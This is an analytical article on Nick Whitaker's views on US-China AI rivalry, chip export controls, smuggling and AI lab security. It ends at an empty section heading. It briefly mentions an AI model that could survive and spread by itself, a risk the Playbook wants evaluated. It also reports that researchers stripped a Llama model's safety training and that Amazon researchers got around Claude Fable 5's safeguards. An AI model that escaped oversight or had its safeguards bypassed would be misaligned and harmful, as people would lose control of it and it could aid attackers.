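# Nick Whitaker on US-China AI competition and semiconductor export controls

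## Who is Nick Whitaker, and why does he want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI?

Nick Whitaker, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, thinks it is vital for the United States to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries are the leading developers of AI, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that the most capable AI systems need. People who write about AI disagree about such export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Some doubt that the controls work, or worry that a race will push developers to neglect safety. Whitaker supports the controls, but he thinks guarding the secrets of American AI companies matters more. He wants the government to leave AI mostly alone, except for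 threats to national security and a few acute harms.

According to his Manhattan Institute page, Nick Whitaker studied philosophy at Brown University, spent a summer at the Hudson Institute and worked on technology and security policy at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. He is a founder and editor of Works in Progress, a magazine about science, technology and economic growth that became part of the payments company Stripe in 2022.

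The magazine grew out of progress studies, a movement concerned with what raises living standards, and this is how he became interested in AI. On the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, he said that growth in the richest economies comes from new ideas, which come from people. An AI that could have ideas and put them to use might therefore become the biggest single source of growth. He also concluded from his reading in progress studies that technologies that improve life are used in war.

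The podcast's host introduced him as chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the Bay Area but didn't name the fund. A securities filing by Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), a San Francisco hedge fund, lists a Nicholas Gross-Whitaker as chief operating officer of the partnership that runs it. The name, job and location match, so he is very probably the same man, though neither source links the two. The fund's founder is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The two men already knew each other, as Aschenbrenner (2024) thanked Whitaker for "publishing help" in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI is heading.

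If the identification is right, he has a stake in some of what he recommends. He wants the government to loosen its rules on energy production and data-center construction, and Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, described a fund that had bet heavily on those businesses, including Bitcoin miners. She put its assets at more than $1.5 billion in March 2026. That figure is probably out of date, since Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund "nearly blew up" in late July. Whitaker published his recommendations in July 2024, though, before the fund made its first sale to investors that November. This possible stake is a reason to check his energy arguments against other people's numbers, but it doesn't make them wrong.

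His main statement is *A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker 2024), a report he wrote for the Institute that July and addressed to whichever administration would take office after that year's election. He discussed it the same summer on 10 Blocks, the podcast of the Institute's magazine, City Journal, which also published his essay "Keeping on the Cutting Edge". His interview with the Center for AI Policy is more searching than the podcast, because the host, Jakub Kraus, kept asking what happens after the United States wins. Judging by the news it discusses, that interview dates from about autumn 2024. His known positions all date from 2024, before the events of the following two years could show whether he was right.

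### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it on huge amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods that let a lab get a better model from the same compute.

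Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreement on the exact threshold, but Whitaker has in mind something that could automate much of the economy. He would give a larger role to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

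### The case for a lead

Whitaker's argument starts with a forecast that AI can keep improving without any fundamental breakthrough. He bases this on scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found in how models improve as they get larger and train on more data with more compute. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which ranked in the 40th percentile of human test-takers on the American law school admission test in 2022, and GPT-4, which reached the 88th the following year. On the bar exam, the models' ranking rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th. He adds that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI, or something like it, before the end of the decade.

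Whitaker notes that scaling laws, strictly speaking, predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next word, and that inferring what it will be able to do is less certain. He also admits that the trend could break, data could run short, or scaling could stop paying for itself.

If the forecast holds, AI will "likely become the single key military technology", and Whitaker gives three ways this could happen: autonomous weapons would let a country field a larger force, AI advisers could do the planning work of top generals, and AI researchers could speed up the invention of further weapons. The Pentagon already had at least 800 unclassified AI projects, and its Replicator program aimed at thousands of autonomous weapons systems within two years. Whitaker says China was also investing heavily in military AI, and he cites Chinese language models such as Kimi as evidence that it could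 build advanced systems.

This is decent evidence that both militaries take AI seriously, but weaker evidence that AI will matter more than every other military technology. General Mark Milley, whom Whitaker cites, thought AI would be ready for command and control of military operations in 10 to 15 years, well after the date the lab chiefs had in mind. The military claim therefore depends on the forecast. If something close to AGI arrives soon, it is hard to see how it could fail to matter in war, but "single key" is too strong if AI stalls at the level of a good assistant.

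His other worry is that advanced AI would let authoritarian governments build surveillance states and dictatorial control at home. This part of his case is thin, because facial recognition is an obvious tool for such a state, and the *Playbook* classes it as narrow AI, the kind that does one job and needs no frontier model. An American lead at the frontier would do little to take it away from a government that already has it. The argument is stronger for future systems that could read and judge everything a population writes, but he doesn't develop it.

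He concludes from these premises that "there is no responsible approach to AI that allows our adversaries to win." On this view, policymakers must ask whether each domestic AI policy risks the American lead.

On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Kraus asked Whitaker what winning the race would consist of and whether building AGI would end it. Whitaker said he wasn't sure whether it would, but that the country at the frontier of a technology gets to set the terms on which others use it. He would rather the United States did so, because he thinks it has broadly brought liberal values to the world. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where the first powers to get the bomb shaped the rules for everyone else. With AI, in his view, the leader would permit civilian development and prohibit military projects, if necessary by disabling foreign data centers. He also thinks a lead would buy time to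 develop AGI safely.

Kraus objected that AI is harder to contain than uranium because computing gets cheaper every year and an algorithm can cross a border by word of mouth. Whitaker largely granted this. He expects the secrets to spread, but he is betting that the first country to reach AGI can set the norms before that happens. On his reasoning, the lead is temporary and worth having only if someone uses it well while it lasts.

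He was also fairly relaxed about the race itself. He thought the United States had the leading companies and the talent, and that another country could not catch up simply by deciding to. But he believed theft could erase that advantage all at once. He therefore cared more about preventing theft than about outrunning China.

### Two goals in tension

Whitaker says that good AI policy has to balance two goals that pull against each other. The government should help American labs to stay in front, and it should stop those same labs from endangering national security, whether by letting spies in or by releasing something dangerous. The *Playbook* sorts its proposals under four principles:

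1. Keep and extend the US lead. This covers lab security, visas for AI researchers, energy and data centers, domestic chip production, and limits on the flow of advanced AI to adversaries.
2. Guard against AI-powered threats. Evaluators should test the largest models, those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. If models of that size turn out to be harmless, the threshold should rise. Developers of frontier models would have to report serious incidents.
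3. Build the government's own competence. He would pay federal AI specialists at least 30% above the standard scale, and raise the budget for testing and standards to match Britain's, then about £100 million a year.
4. Protect human dignity. He suggests a federal ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and a duty to disclose AI in political advertising. On job losses he wants yearly reports and, for the time being, nothing more.

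Whitaker thinks researchers are the largest advantage the United States has. About two-thirds of doctoral students in AI at American universities came from abroad, and 80% of them were still in the country five years after graduating. But an Indian applicant with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years for a green card. Whitaker would exempt people in critical technology fields from the main caps. Because a foreign researcher can also carry secrets home, he would add thorough security vetting for applicants from adversary countries. He does not address whether vetting can catch someone who is recruited or threatened years after arriving.

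AI labs were looking to the Persian Gulf for cheap power, and Whitaker told City Journal that this worried him because some of their potential partners there had ties to the Chinese government. He proposes a bargain in which the government would offer the labs easier permits and federal land for power plants in the United States, and the labs would take security seriously in return. It is a neat idea because each side gets something it wants, but it assumes that the government would hold the labs to their security commitments once the plants were running.

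### A "third way"

In the same interview, Whitaker placed himself between two groups that were then quarrelling online. One was the AI safety advocates, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He credits them with seeing early, around 2010, that AI would matter. But he thinks they fixated on the danger of people losing control of an AI and neglected AI's effects on the labor market and the balance of power between countries.

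The other group called themselves effective accelerationists, a name that mocks the first group, and wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Whitaker complains that many of them underestimate AI. He says they expect it to matter about as much as the internet, and doubt that it could do most of the world's cognitive work or steer every ship and aircraft. He called the quarrel between the two groups "sort of a fake fight", more about temperament than substance, and said that both paid too little attention to foreign policy.

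Whitaker is closer to the safety advocates than this suggests. The *Playbook* warns that the standard way of training models to behave, having people grade their answers, will probably fail once models are more capable than the graders. It asks the government to fund research on overseeing and interpreting such systems, and it wants evaluators to check whether a model could survive and spread by itself. These are all concerns about losing control of AI. Whitaker adds a concern about a foreign rival, but the charge that safety advocates neglect this is too broad. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, notes that Aschenbrenner came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job was to control AI smarter than people. Aschenbrenner's essay has a chapter on securing AI labs.

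Whitaker's *Playbook* cites that essay for its table of test scores, for the weakness of lab security and for its energy forecast, which is the boldest number in the report. The forecast extrapolates from two estimates of the power needed to train one leading model, about 10 megawatts in 2022 and 100 in 2024, by multiplying by ten every two years. That gives 1 gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a nuclear plant, and 100 gigawatts in 2030, which he puts at a quarter of current US energy production (he must mean electricity). Because Whitaker takes the forecast from Aschenbrenner, their agreement on energy is not independent evidence. Kannegieter argues that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

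Whitaker says that if AI advances more slowly than he expects, his measures will have done little to hamper the industry. That is plausible for testing and for hiring experts, which are cheap. For power plants, which are expensive, he argues instead that factories and households could use the electricity anyway.

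## What would he keep from China, and have export controls worked?

Whitaker would keep advanced chips from China now. He also wants BIS to have the authority to cut off China's access to rented computing power and finished models, but not to use it until models could serve as serious weapons. Since he wrote this in 2024, the US government has licensed the sale of a chip he wanted withheld and used powers he would have kept in reserve.

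### Chips

In October 2022 BIS barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips without a license. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the rules to cover those too. Whitaker endorses both sets of rules. He says they have "successfully prevented" the export of advanced AI chips to China, and names Nvidia's A800, H100 and H200 among the chips they kept out.

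That was already too strong when he published it. By then, Nvidia had designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which complied with the tighter rules. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a license for it. Those H20s had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

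Chips also got past the controls through smuggling. Whitaker had some reason to think the trade was small. The year before, the best guess of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or perhaps the low thousands (CNAS, 2023). Smuggling then grew very fast. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On their median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

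The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist were extrapolating from reported cases. Six news outlets had found large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and sellers described using foreign shell companies and labeling shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can list chips they don't have, and the two researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

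I'd give more weight to prices, if they are right.

According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests there was no serious shortage. Epoch AI, however, thinks resale prices could be 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price. If so, the controls at least made Chinese developers pay more for compute.

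Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal channels, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers by how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

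This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second method borrows heavily from Grunewald and Fist, and the first assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

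Even the low end of the range contradicts Whitaker's claim that the rules kept the chips out. But Epoch AI's figures are consistent with a weaker claim, that the rules kept China short of compute. They imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9% of the world's stock. China's low share must be partly due to smaller budgets rather than export controls, and the total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

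BIS was badly equipped to stop the smuggling. Grunewald and Fist found that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. They estimate that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were more than twice its annual enforcement budget. Whitaker knew the agency was weak, and wanted it to modernize its computer systems and blacklist more affiliates of hostile governments. But he named no budget or staffing level, even though his other proposals would give it much more to police. Grunewald and Fist are more practical, suggesting rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, which BIS could require for an export license.

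The Megaspeed case shows that more staff would not solve everything. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

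Diplomacy also reopened the legal trade. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips on Whitaker's list, and in January 2026 his administration began to consider applications case by case. In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that a Commerce official had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had been exported. The first deliveries under China's own import licenses came in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The buyers, ByteDance and Tencent, each had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

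In Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says the company has since stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to October 25. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent. For now, Whitaker has roughly the outcome he wanted on the H200, though the licensing policy is still the opposite of the one he favors.

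### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet. Whitaker's example is iFlytek, which trained models on chips that other companies owned in the United States. In 2024 it was unclear whether BIS had any power over remote access. Whitaker wanted it to, and pointed to the ENFORCE Act, a bill then before Congress.

He did not want BIS to use the power yet. If foreign developers depend on American servers, he argued, they probably lack enough chips and data centers of their own, and Washington can more easily monitor what they train. He thought BIS should shut out customers from countries of concern only when evaluations show that models have powerful weapons capabilities, or that someone could easily add them.

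This trigger could come too late. Whitaker says that nobody knows what a new model can do until its developer has trained and tested it, and by then a Chinese customer could have copied the weights to China. The trigger works if an American model of similar strength shows the dangerous ability first. That's plausible while American labs are ahead, but it makes the safeguard depend on the lead it is meant to protect.

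His point about monitoring also assumes that the servers are in the United States, or at least under American control. Megaspeed served Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, where the US government can see much less.

BIS restricted such arrangements with a new rule in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

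The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one system count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer across several buildings. Providers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying American companies there.

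This rule goes further than Whitaker advised in 2024, because it depends on the amount of compute and the customer's nationality, not on what a model can do. It is a cruder test than his, but BIS can apply it before training starts. It may also leave part of his idea intact, since BIS (2026) describes the rule as aimed at data centers in third countries, not at those inside the United States, which the government can monitor most easily. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd given that Whitaker wants to build policy around BIS.

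### Models

When the host of the City Journal podcast asked how the government would restrict the flow of models to hostile countries, Whitaker said he didn't "quite advocate for that". He wanted BIS to have the power to do so in case a model appeared that could greatly strengthen a hostile military or help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. He thought no model in 2024 came close, and said BIS should not use the power at that point even if it had it.

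For the same reason, he was "highly opposed" to banning open-source models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. He granted that researchers had stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models for about $200. But he said that even without that training, a model's advice on biological weapons was about as helpful as what people could already find on Google. If AI became something like a weapon of mass destruction, he expected open-source supporters to change their minds, just as gun-rights supporters don't ask for nuclear bombs to be freely available.

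This was a sensible reading of the models of 2024, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. If a worrying evaluation comes after a model's release, a ban can stop only future releases. His plan therefore depends on evaluators testing open models reliably before publication.

BIS soon went further than he wanted. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put export controls on some model weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weight control did not cover open models, so the rule did not do what Whitaker most opposed. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on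 weights.

In between, the same administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a letter on June 12, 2026, the commerce secretary told Anthropic that the controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreigners inside it. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was available to the public. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use the model for hacking.

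Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for every customer instead of sorting users by nationality. Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

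The episode supports Whitaker's view that the government might one day need to act quickly against a model. It also roughly fits his trigger, since a way around the safeguards is an easy modification. But he wanted evaluations to decide the matter. Anthropic said that the problem was narrow, that it also affected models that had been on the market for months, and that the government had not sent detailed written evidence. The order also shut out allies and the foreign researchers whom Whitaker considers America's greatest advantage. The government was concerned about more than China, as an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

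Reddie thinks the legal basis is still unsettled. Foreigners use these models over the internet while the weights stay on American servers, and it is debatable whether that use counts as an export. Whitaker had asked for clear powers over models two years earlier. Now that the Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone, companies have even less basis for predicting when the next letter might come.

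### Chip factories and their machines

The October 2022 rules also restrict the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Whitaker cites the announcement of those rules, but makes no separate argument about equipment in the *Playbook* or on the City Journal podcast. This is a gap, because equipment determines how far China can make its own replacements for the chips it isn't allowed to buy.

The hardest machines to replace are for lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. So Chinese factories have to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Since much of the equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, the United States can't enforce these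 limits alone. ABC News reports that senators have proposed compelling both countries to match American restrictions.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes American production of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Whitaker would exempt subsidized factories from the environmental review that federal money triggers, which he says could delay a factory by two years or more. He would steer the grants toward the most advanced AI chips and the packaging technology that joins their parts. He would also remove the law's diversity provisions, such as outreach to businesses owned by women and minorities.

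The environmental exemption is the best of these ideas, and a version of it became law in October 2024. His case against the diversity provisions is weaker because he doesn't estimate how much delay they cause. One of them creates a chief diversity officer at the National Science Foundation, a position that has no role in building chip factories.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

The main argument against chip controls is that they create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. Chinese companies that can't count on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, even if its chips are worse. Their money pays for Huawei's next generation of chips, and their engineers learn to write software for Huawei's hardware. Meanwhile, American companies lose revenue, and the US government loses the influence it has when Chinese developers depend on American technology.

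Whitaker accepts part of this argument when he says that Chinese reliance on American servers is an advantage. He doesn't explain why the same reasoning wouldn't also favor selling chips to China. The best answer is probably that a cloud company can end a rental whenever the government tells it to, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold.

There is some evidence for the objection. James reports that Chinese-made chips already dominated the domestic market by the time the H200 arrived in August 2026. China also restricted imports of the H20 when Washington lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. The 2022 controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that they could never rely on American suppliers, or those leaders may have wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Either way, offering to sell again has not won back much influence, which weakens the argument for loosening the controls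 now.

Huawei could also have a large share of the Chinese market without being able to make many chips, since foreign chips are mostly shut out. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had gained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Excluding H20s, Chinese-made chips and all other legal imports together made up at most about 1 million of these, less than 5% of the world's stock. Some of Huawei's chips weren't made in China, and Grunewald and Fist note that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was under investigation for its part in producing them. They also found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

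The smuggling is further evidence that Huawei can't supply enough good chips, because Chinese developers would otherwise have little reason to go to black-market dealers. The controls have probably given Huawei customers faster than Chinese factories could make chips for them. But these figures stop at the end of 2025. If those factories find a way around the limits on equipment, Huawei will be able to meet that demand, and the case for withholding American chips will be much weaker.

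## Why does he rank protecting AI labs' secrets above chip controls?

Whitaker thinks protecting the labs' secrets would hold China back more than chip controls do, because China would gain more from stolen algorithmic ideas than from smuggled chips. He argues in the *Playbook* that better chips give a lab a marginal advantage, while stealing two years of algorithmic improvements "could easily lead to order-of-magnitude model improvements at no additional cost." Readers can roughly check this comparison because researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves.

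### What two years of secrets are worth

Whitaker's evidence comes from image recognition, where better methods halved the compute needed every nine months. Over 24 months, that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, so a thief with two years of secrets would need about a sixth of the compute. That is a large gain, but a tenfold gain would take 30 months at that pace.

Estimates for language models vary much more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that compute needs halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but its own reconstruction of that period gives a slower rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places the scores of 179 models on one scale, compares them with training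 compute, and estimates a sixfold gain a year, with a very wide margin of error.

| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, used by Whitaker | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Language models, earlier finding | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Language models, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 36 times |
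| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 36 times (1 to 2,500) |

So an order of magnitude is a reasonable guess for language models, but a tenfold saving in compute doesn't make a model ten times better. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. With compute held fixed, two years of better algorithms add about 0.6 points, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 months of progress at the frontier.

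This still compares well with smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled chips had made China's stock of compute about one and a half times as large by the end of 2025. Even the lowest central estimate in the table is larger, at 4.4 times over two years, though the very bottom of Ho and colleagues' range would mean no saving at all. But this comparison covers only the chips that got past the controls. The chips they stopped may be worth far more, although nobody knows how many China would have bought in an open market.

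The calculations also hold only if the thief doesn't already know the methods. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two advances. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2022 DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Because both were public, nobody had to steal them.

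Whitaker answers that the labs have since become more secretive. He told City Journal that they published most of their research until 2022, and that he expected the gaps between them to widen as each made discoveries it kept to itself. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* also reports that top companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret. But Chinese labs make their own advances, and DeepSeek published the methods behind its V3 and R1 models. A thief gains only what American labs have hidden and Chinese labs haven't worked out for themselves, which must be less than two full years of progress. Some of it would leak anyway, as Whitaker conceded when Kraus pointed out that people can pass on an algorithm by word of mouth.

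Stolen methods may also be less useful to someone with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, from about 8 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested each saved less than half the compute. They conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, because some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale.

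Their largest models had only 29 million parameters (learned numbers), so the figures for modern training runs are extrapolations. China also has enough chips to exploit most of what worked in 2023. Still, if the next big gains appear only in the largest American training runs, chip controls will reduce what a thief can do with those gains.

Whitaker doesn't mention one advantage of his ranking, which is that securing a lab doesn't cut Nvidia's revenue or send customers to Huawei. Protecting secrets therefore avoids the main objection to chip controls, even if stolen secrets turn out to be worth less than he thinks.

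### Secrets or weights?

Whitaker argues in an endnote that algorithmic secrets matter more than model weights, the focus of most of the debate about lab security. He says that someone who steals weights gets a copy of one model and can do little to make it more powerful, but stealing the methods would let them train better models for years.

On the Center for AI Policy podcast, by contrast, he warned that a thief could take "an entire AI system" by copying its weights, and he called lab security the top priority for the next year. He worried about North Korea and criminal hackers as well as China.

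The two positions are consistent if the value of what is stolen depends on who steals it. North Korea can't train a frontier model, so it has little use for the recipe, but it could run a stolen model. China has the chips and engineers to use the recipe. The endnote underrates weights, though, because developers can improve a finished model by training it further. And if a model becomes good at AI research, as Whitaker expects, whoever has its weights could also use it to develop new algorithms.

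He thought the labs were protecting neither. He recalled on the podcast that Google DeepMind had rated itself below the second level of RAND's five-level security scale, which suggested that ordinary hacking groups could get in. The *Playbook* relies here on *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs "treat security as an afterthought."

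There is some sign that the problem persisted. After a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* said the company's security practices did not seem adequate to protect dangerous capabilities. This is one outlet's opinion of one company, but Anthropic had built a model that the US government considered dangerous enough to put under export controls.

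### The engineer who copied Google's files

Whitaker told City Journal that there were "very pronounced examples" of both hacking and theft by insiders, but he described only one, the case of Linwei Ding. Ding, a Google software engineer who Whitaker said was no "James Bond criminal mastermind", copied company documents into Apple Notes and saved them as PDFs.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then began founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

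A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the prosecution had to show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found no sign that Ding meant to give that government secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

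Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day for the thefts. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also reports more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

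The Ding case is good evidence that an insider needs very little skill to take a great deal from a leading AI company, but it is weaker evidence for ranking secrets above chips. Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, rather than the training methods Whitaker has in mind. The stolen material would mostly have helped a Chinese company build its own substitute for the hardware that export controls deny it.

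### Export rules for ideas

Whitaker would protect the secrets by treating them as exports. The United States has two sets of export rules. The State Department runs the stricter one, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for technology developed for military use. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for commercial technology that also has military uses.

Whitaker rejects ITAR because it would allow only "US persons", essentially citizens and permanent residents, to work on the controlled technology. Labs depend on foreign researchers, and most of their business is civilian. ITAR also barely addresses hacking, which he considers a greater danger than spies on the staff, since few employees can see a lab's most important secrets. He therefore wants BIS to write new rules for advanced AI under the EAR.

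These rules would require labs to meet at least NIST SP 800-171, a cybersecurity standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on outside computers, such as those of contractors and universities. Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy that this was about right for the next generation of models. As models became more dangerous, labs would move up to the security of companies that build nuclear submarines, then to that of the Manhattan Project, and finally to something better, since Soviet spies got into it. He thought demanding the strictest measures immediately was neither feasible nor desirable.

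Matching security to what a model can do makes sense for its weights but much less sense for algorithmic secrets, which by his own account are valuable because someone could use them to train more powerful models later. A method stolen from a harmless model in 2024 could have been used to build a dangerous one in 2026. On his reasoning, labs should protect their best ideas well before their models look threatening.

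He would also bar lab employees from publishing the secrets behind models with military uses and from taking jobs with companies tied to a hostile state. A publication ban would change little for the leading labs, which already publish less for commercial reasons. The hiring rule might not have applied to Ding, because the judge in his case found no indication that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

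### Foreign researchers

Whitaker's export rules conflict with his wish to recruit more foreign researchers. Using the EAR would reduce this conflict less than he suggests, because its existing rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. If BIS controlled a lab's training methods, a Chinese researcher on a temporary visa would need a license to see them.

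His immigration plan could solve much of this, though he doesn't make the connection. Besides lifting the green-card caps, he wants the government to process leading researchers' final applications within 45 days. He expects exceptional AI researchers to get permanent residence in under six months. The restriction on sharing technology with them would then no longer apply. Recruiting them also denies their skills to rivals, which may keep ideas from China more effectively than securing documents.

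The plan relies heavily on security vetting, but a background check when Ding was hired would probably have found nothing. Reuters reports that he joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was courting him. Limits on what each employee can open and copy would have been more likely to stop him, and they work equally well against American employees.

### Power plants in return for security

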